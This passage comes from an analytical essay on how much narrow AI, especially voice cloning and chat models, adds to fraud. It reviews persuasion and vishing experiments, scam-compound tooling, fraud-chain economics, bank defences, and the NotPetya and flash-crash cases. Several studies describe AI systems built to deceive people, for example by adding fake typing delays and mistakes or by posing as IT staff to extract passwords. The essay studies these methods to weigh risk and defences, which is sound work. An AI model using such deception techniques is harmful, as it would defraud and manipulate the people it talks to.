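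This is the closest test so far of whether a machine can replace a scammer's labour, but the gap in compliance could be due to chance or to the choice of apps. Every volunteer had both partners, so the strength of the result depends on how many installed both apps. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the model's, and about 18% of the time if nobody installed both. The human partners also recommended a puzzle app, while the model recommended a productivity app, which some volunteers may have found more useful.

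The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and, in many compounds, face violence if they miss their targets. The 18% is therefore a beginner's success rate. Using that rate, c is (46 − 18) / 46, or 61%, but it would be smaller in a comparison with an experienced scammer who succeeded more often.

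The model seems to have won people over by being attentive. Volunteers sent it most of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". The researchers had built components around the language model to summarise each day's chat for the model to refer back to, restart the conversation after a long silence, and add typing delays and small mistakes. When the model forgot a volunteer's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted the excuse.

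The study banned calls and voice notes, so the model did not use a voice, and it did not imitate anyone the volunteers knew. It succeeded through general conversational skill, memory and persistence. The result is evidence that AI can take over much of a scammer's work, but it is almost no evidence that a narrow system can.

The same researchers also interviewed scam insiders. All 34 of those interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Face-swapping software was also routine, but for brief video calls to "verify" an invented persona. The interviews suggest that this narrow tool helps to maintain a deception that written conversation has already established. Senior staff still take over to extract the money.

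### Automated telephone calls

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, a telephone scam bot built from commercial services. One program transcribes what the person on the phone says, a language model composes the reply, and a text-to-speech program reads it out in a stock voice.

The researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company. Each answered three calls from the bot, and in one of them it tried to extract a secret, such as the secretary's password or the chief executive's direct number. The secret was disclosed by 124 people (52%). The researchers varied only the warnings. Of the participants told only to act professionally, 77% disclosed the secret, compared with 33% of those told that the company had already suffered telephone attacks and that staff had to protect its information.

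No human caller made the same calls, so the experiment has a p₁ but no p₀. The bot posed as an IT specialist, a personnel officer or the head of a partner company. The participants had never heard any of these people speak, so cloning their voices would have added nothing, and the persuasion came from the language model.

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested whether software could carry out a theft while talking to the victim. It succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts (36%), and many of the failures came from mishearing a password or username. A bank transfer took 26 steps on the bank's website and about three minutes. Because a researcher played a victim who believed everything, the success rate does not measure persuasion. The experiment tested breadth and a limited form of agency, the properties that a narrow system lacks.

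Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, surveyed 4,100 American adults. Each participant heard or read one call, from either a human speaker or one of six AI voice systems, and rated it. Across all calls, 16.5% answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they would do what the caller asked.

The highest rate in the survey, 36.1%, was for a call in which a cloned voice played the listener's sister in trouble. The call did not test the effect of cloning a familiar voice, because the 4,100 participants had to imagine that the voice belonged to someone they knew. A human-voiced request for a donation reached 32.6% without imitating anyone.

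The story made a large difference even when the type of voice stayed the same. According to *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' own summary, the odds of compliance were 5.33 times as high for the sister call as for a routine call about a MasterCard account. Since 36.1% complied with the sister call, this implies a rate of roughly 10% for the MasterCard call. The donation call used the same five AI voice systems as the MasterCard call, but its odds were about three times as high, which implies a rate of about 24%, more than double the MasterCard rate.

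The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive participants found the caller, whether or not they thought the caller was human. The best AI voices did about as well as human ones in many comparisons, and sometimes slightly better. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main present risk is cheap automation rather than "superhuman" persuasion, although they don't rule out such persuasion in later systems.

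### What the voice adds by itself

To isolate the effect of the voice, an experiment has to keep the words and the claimed identity the same. Tu, Doupé and colleagues came close to this in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), before voice cloning was cheap. They made recorded scam calls to 3,000 staff phone numbers at Arizona State University, randomly assigned to ten groups of 300, without warning the staff. The calls asked for the last four digits of the person's Social Security number. The researchers counted people as possibly tricked if they entered digits and did not later say they had seen through the scam.

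The same message, supposedly from the US tax authority, possibly tricked 2 of 300 people who were sent it in a synthetic voice and 6 of 300 who were sent it in a human voice. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a real effect of the voice. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 1,150 people per group.

Changing the story had a much clearer effect. Two groups of 300 people received calls in the same kind of synthetic voice and from the same area code. A threat from the tax authority possibly tricked 6 people in one group, while a warning from an invented university office about withheld pay possibly tricked 21 in the other. The more relevant story made a large difference, as it did in the 2026 survey.

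Neither study tested the advantage that matters for CEO fraud, which is that the target already knows the voice. *Digital Lyrebirds*, by Schanke, Burtch and Ray, describes experiments that did vary how familiar the voice was. People played an investment game with a talking chatbot, which they could entrust with money. The chatbot spoke either in a random voice or in a clone of the player's own voice, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. Players trusted it more with the cloned voice, and telling them that it was a bot made no difference.

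Here the voice alone changed a decision about money. But people may trust their own voice because it resembles them, and they don't believe that the speaker is really them, whereas an employee obeys a cloned voice because they believe their boss is speaking. The game therefore shows that a voice can affect trust, but it doesn't measure how often a voice would make people believe a false identity.

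*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* tested whether students' impressions of a lecturer's personality carried over to an animated character with the lecturer's cloned voice. The students knew the lecturer, but their judgments often depended on whether the voice suited the character's appearance. The researchers conclude that their results temper the fear that cloned voices straightforwardly manipulate people. However, they measured impressions and did not ask students to do anything for the character. A mismatch between voice and appearance also would not arise on a telephone call, where the listener sees no face.

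*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) is the experiment closest to a family emergency scam. The researchers recruited 14 participants, in seven pairs of relatives or friends. They cloned voices that the people receiving the calls knew, and made the calls appear to come from a trusted number. They found the combination highly persuasive, and participants saw family code words as the only immediate defence. The study included too few calls to give a useful success rate. The researchers also used the cloned voice and the trusted number together, and their analysis of what participants said can't show how many would have complied if the caller had sounded like someone else.

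### Why the rates don't carry over to crime

According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of risks from advanced AI, AI-written persuasion matches human-written persuasion in experiments. Individual cases of AI fraud are well established, but systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the report's warning that easily available tools have "substantially lowered the barrier" to producing harmful synthetic content at scale. The law firm Hogan Lovells points to research in the report on whether AI voices can fool listeners. Listening tests like that of Barrington and colleagues don't show whether people would comply with a scam, because no participant had to decide whether to send money.

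Compliance rates in the experiments range from a few per cent to more than half, largely because the researchers asked different people for different things.

| Experiment | What participants expected | What they were asked to give | Share who complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, AI emails, 2024 | Marketing emails | A click | 54% |
| Heiding and Lermen, 2025 | A study of behaviour with emails | A click | 11% |
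| Gressel and colleagues, 2025 | Two human chat partners | Installation of a harmless app | 46% |
| Figueiredo and colleagues, 2024 | Paid role-play with telephone calls | An invented secret | 52% |
| Heiding and colleagues, voice survey, 2026 | A survey about a recording or transcript | A statement of willingness | 16.5%, including "unsure" |
| Tu and colleagues, 2019 | Nothing | Part of a Social Security number | 3.7% |

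Low stakes probably make people more compliant. A secretary in a role-play loses nothing by revealing an invented password, and clicking a link is a much smaller step than sending $5 million. Expecting a test can make people less compliant. Heiding and Lermen think that their older volunteers may have been unusually cautious because they knew they were in a study of emails and received several within a few days. But participants who expect marketing emails have a good reason to click on one.

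Consent also removes a step at which many real frauds fail. Volunteers have already agreed to answer the telephone or keep chatting, whereas most people who receive a scam call never engage with it. The recorded calls by Tu and colleagues possibly tricked 111 of 3,000 people, or 3.7%, but most of the calls reached voicemail, and only 256 people listened and pressed a key to continue. The 111 are 43% of those 256, so among people who engage, a crude recorded call can achieve a rate close to the 46% and 52% in the AI experiments.

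The proportion c may carry over to real targets better than the rates do. If real targets are ten times less likely than volunteers to comply with either version of a deception, p₁ and p₀ both fall by a factor of ten and c stays the same. But the two rates may not fall by the same factor. A request for a large payment may make an employee listen more carefully to the voice, which would make a good clone more useful. It may also trigger a company rule that requires a second person to approve the payment, and then even a perfect clone might not help.

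Researchers often use substitutes for real fraud because of ethical limits. The study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people how suspicious they found AI-written emails, because sending the emails to their intended targets would have raised serious ethical concerns. Gressel and colleagues used an app because they could not ethically simulate a theft. These substitutes leave out the decision that matters most in a fraud.

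### What a clean test would need

In a clean test of voice cloning, every target would get the same caller, script and displayed number, but only a randomly chosen group would hear the cloned voice. The targets would have to know the person the caller claims to be. They would also have to be able to ask questions, since a recording can't test real-time impersonation.

The simplest comparison is between calls in the cloned voice and calls in the caller's own, but these would differ in more than the voice. Voice conversion adds a delay and may distort the sound, and a caller who knows that the clone is running may speak more confidently. Researchers could avoid both problems by running the software on every call, with the boss's voice for half of the targets and a stranger's voice for the rest, without the caller knowing which.

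This design would measure what the right voice adds to one particular plan. Comparing the clone with the thieves' best alternative would require a third group that receives a deception needing no familiar voice, such as a call from someone posing as the boss's lawyer. If the cloned voice persuades 8% of targets, the wrong voice 1% and the fake lawyer 6%, then c is 88% against the wrong voice but only 25% against the lawyer, and the 25% is closer to the real uplift.

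A further comparison could separate the effect of the voice from that of the conversation. In each group, a person would make half of the calls and a language model would make the other half, speaking through the same software. If the clone raises compliance equally with either caller, the narrow capability accounts for the increase. If it helps only when a capable speaker makes the call, the harm depends on a combination of skills, although a human criminal could still supply the conversation.

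Such a test would need many targets. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

people. If the clone raises compliance from 5% to 10%, that is about 430 per group. If it raises compliance from 0.6% to 1.2%, which would be nearer to the estimated success rate of the New York scheme, each group needs about 3,900.

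Nobody appears to have published a test that meets these conditions. The calls by Tu and colleagues set a precedent for randomly assigning people who don't expect a test, but they also show the difficulties. The university's review board approved the deception because asking for consent would have alerted the staff. The researchers explained the study to participants after the request for digits, and recorded only that someone had pressed a key, not which digits. Complaints still led to a pause of about 12 hours, and the university's personnel department refused to let the researchers use its name. Cloning a real manager's voice would also require that manager's consent.

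Commissioned security tests, like NCC Group's calls with live voice conversion, are a more practical option. The client can authorise the calls, the manager can agree to the cloning, and the testers can block any payment. To make these tests an experiment, the testers would have to choose at random which employees hear the manager's cloned voice, and pool results from enough companies to reach the required sample size.

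## Which steps of a fraud limit how much can be stolen?

A fraud has five steps: the thief finds a target, makes contact, gains the target's trust, obtains a payment and keeps the money. A cloned voice helps mainly with gaining trust, so how much more it lets the thief steal depends largely on the other four steps. A security test can end when the employee agrees to pay, but a thief still has to receive the money and keep it.

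### Improving one step

Suppose that a group tries to reach N people a month, and that each step succeeds with some probability once the previous one has. The number of completed frauds is

F = min(N × p(contact) × p(trust) × p(payment), K)

where K is the number of thefts the group can cash out in a month, and "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. If the group tries 1,000 people, gets 10% of them talking, convinces half of those and gets 40% of the convinced to pay, it completes 20 frauds. A cloned voice that raises the trust step from 0.5 to 0.95 brings this to 38, or 1.9 times as many. Even a perfect imitation could only double the original number.

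The better voice adds no thefts if the group's bank accounts can handle only 20 a month, but it adds ten a month if they can handle 30.

The gain could be much larger if trust was rare. Raising the probability of trust from 0.05 to 0.95 would multiply completed frauds by 19. The New York scheme's estimated success rate of 1% or less combines all the steps, so it can't be used to determine whether trust was rare. Perhaps half the companies engaged and almost none believed the caller, or perhaps very few engaged and most of those believed. In the experiment by Tu and colleagues, most calls reached voicemail, where a more convincing voice would have had little chance to help.

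### How many people are worth pursuing?

The calculation so far takes the number of targets as given. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains how a scammer would choose that number. Emailing a million people costs almost nothing, but corresponding with those who reply takes a lot of work. Someone who writes back for weeks and then doesn't pay wastes the scammer's time.

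In Herley's model, the offender can reach N people, and a share d of them would pay if pursued. Each of these potential victims brings a net gain of G, and each wasted pursuit costs C. The offender can't see who will pay but can rank people by clues such as their job or where they live, and has to decide how far down the ranking to go. That decision fixes t, the share of potential victims pursued, and f, the share of everyone else pursued. The expected return is

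E = N[d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C]

Going further down the ranking raises both t and f, but each further step finds fewer victims and more people who will never pay. The offender should stop when the next victims bring in only as much as the extra wasted pursuits cost. Setting the derivative of E with respect to f to zero gives

d·G·(dt/df) = (1 − d)·C

dt/df = ((1 − d)/d) × (C/G)

Here dt/df is the rate at which t rises with f, and the d in it is calculus notation, not the share d. A high rate means that the offender should pursue only the most promising people.

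Suppose that one person in 1,000 would pay and that G is $2,000. If a wasted pursuit costs $50, the best stopping point has a slope of 999 × 50/2,000, or about 25. If the cost falls to $0.50, the slope is about 0.25. How many people this adds depends on how good the ranking is. In one of Herley's examples, the offender compares a random potential victim with a random other person and ranks the victim higher 90% of the time. Applying that example to a population of one million gives these results:

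| Cost of a wasted pursuit | People who would pay if pursued | People pursued | Victims | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1,000 | about 3,800 | 190 | $200,000 |
| $0.50 | 1,000 | about 445,000 | 950 | $1.7 million |
| $50 | 100 | about 40 | 2 | $1,300 |
| $0.50 | 100 | about 79,000 | 65 | $91,000 |

When one person in 1,000 would pay, the lower cost multiplies the number of victims by five and the profit by eight. It also means that more than 440,000 people who will never pay have to deal with a scammer.

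Fraud is also harder to deter when pursuing a target is cheap. Herley counts people as potential victims only if the offender can extract their money, so banks that block transfers reduce the number of potential victims, as does greater public suspicion. If defences cut that number from 1,000 to 100, actual victims fall by a factor of about 120 when a wasted pursuit costs $50, but only by about 15 when it costs $0.50.

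In this model, a cloned voice raises d, but it doesn't bring about this saving, because a person still has to hold every conversation. If it made 1.9 times as many people willing to pay, the number of victims when a wasted pursuit costs $50 would rise from 190 to about 570. The increase is more than 1.9-fold because more people would also be worth pursuing. But the offender would have to find out whose voice each target trusts and get a recording of it. If that work tripled the cost of a wasted pursuit to $150, the number of victims would fall to about 250.

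The cost falls to cents only if software conducts the conversation. *The AI Fraud Factory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports Heiding and colleagues' estimates of how profitable telephone scams are with human callers and with AI voice systems. They assumed that a human caller earns the average American wage of $34.55 an hour and makes twelve five-minute calls an hour, which works out to about $2.90 a call. They also assumed that a successful theft brings in $450 and that only 0.6% of the people who seem persuaded actually pay. Under these assumptions, the human operation loses around $27 an hour, while several AI voice systems make a profit.

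These figures imply that a human caller brings in about $7.50 an hour, so an operation with labour costs below that could already make money without AI. The profitable AI systems also listen, decide what to say and answer, which is much more than imitating a voice.

Herley's model also explains why scammers say they are from Nigeria. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. A story that most people recognise as a scam drives away those who would otherwise have caught on later, after taking up hours of the scammer's time. If language models make correspondence almost effortless, scammers have less reason to put sceptics off, and their first messages should become more believable.

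### What offenders use AI for

The largest fraud operations depend on a lot of human labour. In scam compounds, which are guarded sites mostly in Southeast Asia, workers defraud people abroad. Many of these workers are trafficking victims. A United Nations report estimates that scams caused losses of $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025 (Associated Press, *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech*, 2026). The estimate covers victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand (Koroleva, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, 2026). It includes scams of every kind, so it does not isolate AI's contribution.

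The scam compounds do use AI. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates criminal networks, interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and analysed the source code of two toolsets they used, 007TG and KT Smart Translation. It found that a network of companies had built leading AI models into the scammers' software.

Eric Huber, who investigates criminal groups for TD Bank, demonstrated similar tools at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 (Witts, 2026, *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*). One program translates for workers who speak only one or two languages. Another, Editone, suggests replies based on the victim's profile and the worker's invented persona, and includes voice cloning. A third tracks each victim's progress and sets daily contact targets, and the compounds punish workers who miss their targets.

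Huber stressed that these tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate the scam. Later coverage made the change sound more complete. *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (Seals, 2026), in Dark Reading, concentrated on criminals' ability to get past identity checks. Witts describes voice cloning as one feature of a program for writing replies.

The UN's migration agency says that its caseload of people trafficked into scam centres is growing and that many of them are educated English speakers, the Associated Press reports. This suggests that AI isn't yet replacing the workers and that translation software hasn't removed the need for English. AI could still be having a large effect, because a tool that makes each worker more productive can also make it profitable to hold more workers.

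AI may have begun to replace workers in the scam compounds, starting with the easiest work. Ling Li, who studies the compounds, told Fortune (2025) that AI already writes and sends the first messages in some of them and may eventually take over later steps. The experiment in which a language model won more trust than novice human partners suggests that AI could handle those later steps.

Criminal forums show how smaller operators use AI. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a collection of more than 100 million posts and read a sample of 3,202 threads. They report that these offenders used language models and image generators mainly for schemes that earn little each time, such as mass-produced web pages, e-books and some romance scams. They found no market for AI services that automate cashing out.

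Forum users often discussed voice cloning but disagreed about whether it worked. One user, who sold sexual content under an invented identity, said in early 2025 that real-time voice cloning made customers trust the persona more. Some customers still wanted a photograph with their name on it, and a few got a live deepfake video call. None of this involved imitating someone the customer knew. Hughes and colleagues found little direct evidence about AI in corporate fraud, and they suggest that more professional groups commit this fraud and don't discuss it on these forums. Their main analysis also stops in January 2026, before newer models became widespread.

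Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, looked at where in the fraud chain offenders talk about AI. They collected 373,024 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, a large English-language darknet forum, and sorted the communities by stage of fraud. Only 1,102 posts and comments (0.3%) mentioned AI, including 682 in the hacking community, five in the laundering community and three in the community about targeting banks.

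Those two communities are small, but AI also made up a smaller share of their discussion, about 0.05% compared with 1% in the hacking community. Terms for artificial images, video and voices matched 242 times. Of those matches, 218 were for "deepfake" and only 24 were for "voice cloning", the voice company ElevenLabs and every other term in the category. But these counts measure only discussion, and a successful voice-cloning group has good reasons not to advertise its methods.

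Europol, the European Union's police agency, describes a larger effect. Its yearly cybercrime assessment, *IOCTA 2026* (2026), says that generative AI has made CEO fraud and other business email compromise more realistic and has made it easier to tailor stories to victims. Europol also forecasts that offenders will automate parts of the process with AI agents, raising the threat to "unprecedented levels".

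INTERPOL estimates that fraud using AI is 4.5 times as profitable as fraud without it, according to the Irish Examiner's *Interpol*. The figure covers every use of AI, from translation to fake documents. Well-organised groups may also have adopted AI first, and they would probably have earned more than others even without AI.

This evidence suggests that AI has mainly made it cheaper to contact victims and gain their trust. Most of the saving comes from programs that write and translate, which can do a much wider range of tasks than a voice cloner.

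### Can offenders launder more?

Stolen bank passwords are worth little to a thief who can't move the money. Herley notes that offenders may steal millions of passwords but still need to recruit "mules", people who receive stolen money and pass it on. A shortage of mules would keep K low.

Cryptocurrency has raised that limit. Europol says criminals sent more than €1.3 billion in bitcoin through one service, Cryptomixer, between 2016 and November 2025, when police shut it down. Such "mixers" combine many people's funds so that investigators can't easily tell whose money went where. One common mixing method takes up to an hour per round, so offenders in a hurry use automated exchanges that settle immediately, or move funds from one blockchain to another. They also use app-based banks that open accounts quickly.

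Criminal groups now sell one another laundering services, along with fraud tools and recruitment, according to *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026) from UNICRI, a United Nations crime research institute. An earlier UN estimate, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, put the annual profits of scam centres at just under $40 billion. Laundering capacity is large worldwide, so a shortage of it is unlikely to stop a well-connected group from exploiting a more convincing voice.

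A newcomer may face a much lower limit. Sundriyal and colleagues found only 259 users active in both the bank-targeting and laundering communities, compared with about 892 expected by chance, so the people who attack banks and the people who launder money seem to be mostly different. An amateur with a $5 voice-cloning subscription would still have to find and pay a launderer, then trust that stranger with the money. This weakens the argument that cheap cloning would quickly bring many new people into CEO fraud.

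Using AI to forge identity documents could loosen the limit. According to SmarterArticles, which cites Seals's reporting, Nigerian fraud rings use a kit called ProKYC to make false pictures of a person holding an identity document, with location data that can make a photograph taken in Nigeria appear to come from Sydney. Such pictures can help offenders open accounts in other names. Forging documents is also a narrow capability, and it would help thieves whether or not they clone voices. Where a shortage of accounts holds offenders back, it could increase losses more than better voice cloning would.

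### What stops a convincing impostor?

Some defences work before the target hears a voice. Europol reports that in October 2025, police from four countries arrested a group in Latvia that rented out telephone numbers to criminals. The group ran 40,000 SIM cards in about 1,200 devices, and its customers used them to create more than 49 million online accounts. Closing such a service makes contacting targets more expensive, at least until offenders find another supplier.

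At the trust step, the simplest defence is to hang up and call the supposed boss on a number the company already has. The call reaches the real person, so the quality of the imitation no longer matters. If employees do this for a share r of fraudulent requests, and the check always works, completed frauds fall to 1 − r of their previous level. A clone that raises trust from 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies frauds by 1.9, so the check cancels the entire gain if

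1.9 × (1 − r) = 1

which gives r = 47%. Employees would need to make the call in just under half of the cases. The difficulty is that they have to make it when the story is convincing, and offenders invent secret acquisitions precisely to discourage such calls. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises victims never to change payment details without checking with the intended recipient, but it gives no figures on how often such checks prevent a theft.

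Requiring a second person to approve a payment helps only if that person checks something other than the voice. Suppose both approvers hear the same caller and judge independently. A poor imitation that convinces each of them half the time convinces both in 25% of cases, while a clone that convinces each 95% of the time convinces both in 90%. The better voice therefore multiplies successful frauds by 3.6, compared with 1.9 when there is only one approver, so a badly designed control can make the clone more important.

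The known cases fit this distinction. At the New York investment firm, operations staff stopped a payment that a colleague had authorised. At Fideuram, the finance director acted on instructions from the chairman, who had been deceived, so involving a second person added no independent check.

Payment delays give the victim or the bank more time to discover the fraud. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, argue that gaining time matters more than predicting every fraud perfectly. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay could have saved much of the money in the Hong Kong fraud, because the transfers took about a week.

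But waiting doesn't help a victim who never becomes suspicious. Through Operation Level Up, American authorities look for people caught in ongoing cryptocurrency investment scams and warn them. They notified 3,780 people in 2025, and 78% had not realised they were being defrauded, according to the FBI. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved these people about $226 million, or $60,000 each. That estimate depends on a guess about how much more they would have sent, and it equals less than 3% of reported investment fraud losses that year.

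### How much can banks recover?

Recalling transfers is the defence with the best figures. If a victim reports a fraudulent transfer soon enough, the FBI's recovery team asks the receiving bank to freeze the money. If the money has already left that bank, the team can trace it to the next account. For transfers abroad, the team works with foreign police and the US Treasury. The 2025 totals come from the FBI's annual report and its summary of domestic cases. Subtracting the domestic losses from the overall total gives the international losses.

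| Recall cases, 2025 | Number | Money sent | Money frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| International | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| All cases | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |
| *Of which:* victims aged 60 and over | 642 | $65 million | $33 million | 50% |
| *Of which:* critical infrastructure organisations | 655 | $261 million | $147 million | 56% |

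In these cases, recall cut the thieves' takings by more than half, however convincing the deception had been. A 58% recovery would more than offset a clone that multiplies completed frauds by 1.9, because thieves would keep 1.9 × 0.42, or about 80%, of what they would have kept from the original number of frauds with no recovery.

However, the process covers few frauds. The 3,900 cases were 0.4% of the complaints IC3 received in 2025, and the frozen money was 3% of all reported losses. The cases are not a random sample, because victims who notice quickly and know the account details have a better chance of recovery. Victims also may not get frozen money back. Bank recalls are much less useful when the victim pays in cryptocurrency, which was involved in more than half of reported losses.

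Recovery also depends on luck and on cooperation abroad. Fideuram, for example, got back more than €40 million from a Chinese bank. Thieves who expect a recall can move the money faster or split it up. The FBI describes cases in which criminals take over a victim's account and make 50 or more transfers to different accounts at the same time.

Reimbursement rules decide who bears the loss after a theft. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most individuals tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. This protects households even when the imitation is perfect. It also gives the receiving firm a reason to look for mule accounts, which could reduce how much money thieves can launder.

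Theft has not clearly fallen under the rule. Total losses to authorised push payment fraud rose by 19% in 2025, the rule's first full year, although impersonation fraud shrank. These totals include money that was later refunded, so they don't show how much households finally lost. They also can't show what would have happened without the rule.

### Do good defences make the capability matter less?

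In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most protection against misuse should come from outside the model. A language model asked for a persuasive email often can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a thief, because the harm depends on the context. An email filter, browser or bank has more of that context.

The fraud chain supports this argument. In the earlier example, a better voice added 18 frauds a month to the 20 already being completed. If employees call back on 95% of fraudulent requests, those 20 fall to one and the better voice adds only 0.9, although it still multiplies completed frauds by 1.9. Call-backs work against human mimics and silicone masks as well as voice clones, so a company doesn't need to know which technique the offender will use.

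Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They criticise persuasion experiments in which people lose little or nothing by agreeing. This objection is weaker for impersonation, because an employee who thinks the boss is calling to request a payment believes the payment serves the company.

More seriously, companies do not always use the controls they have. Even the bank Fideuram caught the fraud too late. Defences make the clone less important only if they work on the day of the call, when a senior person may be demanding speed and secrecy.

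Households have even less protection. A parent who hears a child begging for help has no payment limit set by someone else and no colleague who must approve the transfer. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to online crime in 2025, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*. Only $65 million of this age group's losses, less than 1%, reached the FBI's recall process. Of that money, 50% was frozen, close to the 56% for critical infrastructure organisations. The main problem for older victims therefore seems to be that no recall starts in time, or that they paid in a way a bank can't reverse.

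Banks and governments can supply some of the controls a household lacks, as Britain has done with refunds and longer holds on suspicious payments. In the United States, federal rules on electronic transfers generally protect people from payments they did not authorise, but not from payments a thief tricked them into sending. An American family deceived by a cloned voice could therefore lose savings that a British family would recover if its bank refunded the payment in full.

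So far, the lack of household controls has contributed far more to losses from other frauds than from cloned voices. "Distress" scams that mentioned AI made up a tiny part of reported losses in 2025, and investment fraud, the largest category, seldom requires imitating someone the victim knows. The risk from cloned voices would grow if software could also find relatives, obtain recordings of them and hold the conversations, because each call would then cost very little and most families would have no protection except their own suspicion.

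## Have other narrow systems caused outsized harm?

An impostor has to deceive victims one at a time, with a new story for each payment, but some narrow software can harm many people at once. NotPetya was malware that destroyed data around the world in 2017. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs drove American share prices down within minutes. In an experiment published in 2022, researchers used a drug-design model to search for poisons instead of medicines. Only the drug-design model is AI in the modern sense, but the other programs were at least as narrow as a voice cloner, so they are still evidence on whether great harm requires broad ability.

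### NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya to cripple organisations in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands money for the key, but paying was useless because the attackers had not designed it to keep track of the keys (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020, *Pirates without Borders*). The program could do little except copy itself to other computers and make their data unreadable.

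The attackers first hacked an accounting program that firms across Ukraine used to report their taxes. This got NotPetya into most companies operating in the country, including the local offices of multinationals. From there it spread through company networks by using a leaked tool from the US National Security Agency to enter computers that lacked a recent security update, and by collecting passwords from the memory of infected machines. Microsoft had already released the update, but NotPetya could steal an administrator's password from a single computer without it and use that password to enter updated computers.

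People set NotPetya's goal, gave it initial access to networks and built its tools. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) accuses four named officers of writing parts of the program, though no court has tested the charges. Once released, NotPetya needed no further direction. Maersk's security chief, Andrew Powell, estimated that it damaged about 600 companies, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*. A team breaking into one company a day by hand would have needed about 20 months to reach that many, and the first victims would have warned the rest. NotPetya was therefore superhuman in speed, but its ability to break in came from the people who built its tools.

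The loss estimates vary because they cover different things.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Security company Cybereason, early running total | $1.2 billion | Losses that companies had reported so far |
| Crosignani and colleagues, direct costs | $1.8 billion | Costs reported by eight large companies outside Ukraine |
| Crosignani and colleagues, indirect costs | $7.3 billion | Losses of those companies' customers |
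| White House assessment | More than $10 billion | All damage |

The first figure comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, which thought the real costs were probably much higher. *Wired* published the last and best-known figure in a passage that Xanni (2018) quotes. Tom Bossert, a former Homeland Security adviser, confirmed that figure to the magazine. The White House's public statement had mentioned only "billions of dollars in damage" (Insurance Journal, 2018).

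Named victims explain only part of the $10 billion. A list in Zinio of six of the largest, headed by the drug company Merck at $870 million, adds up to about $2.3 billion. The rest would have to come from Ukrainian organisations, companies that didn't disclose their losses, and indirect losses. Crosignani and colleagues found direct and indirect costs that add up to $9.1 billion, which is close to the White House figure but only weak support for it. Their total leaves out Ukraine, where the security company ESET estimated that NotPetya did 80% of its damage, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The indirect part also depends heavily on the method used. Roland (2020) reported in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers of companies* that an earlier version of the study put it at $15 billion.

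Even the lowest estimate, $1.2 billion, is more than the $893 million in total losses that Americans reported in 2025 in complaints mentioning AI. Some of the harm was not financial. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost access for about a week to computers it used for surgery, radiology, cardiology and other work. NotPetya is the clearest evidence that software without general intelligence, or any goal of its own, can do outsized harm.

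### The flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their report.

By 2:30 p.m., worries about European debt had made traders nervous and driven many buyers away. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund's program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

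The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers can trade within milliseconds. These firms avoid holding many contracts for long, so they soon started to sell too. When they couldn't find enough other buyers, they passed the same contracts back and forth among themselves. In one period of about 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

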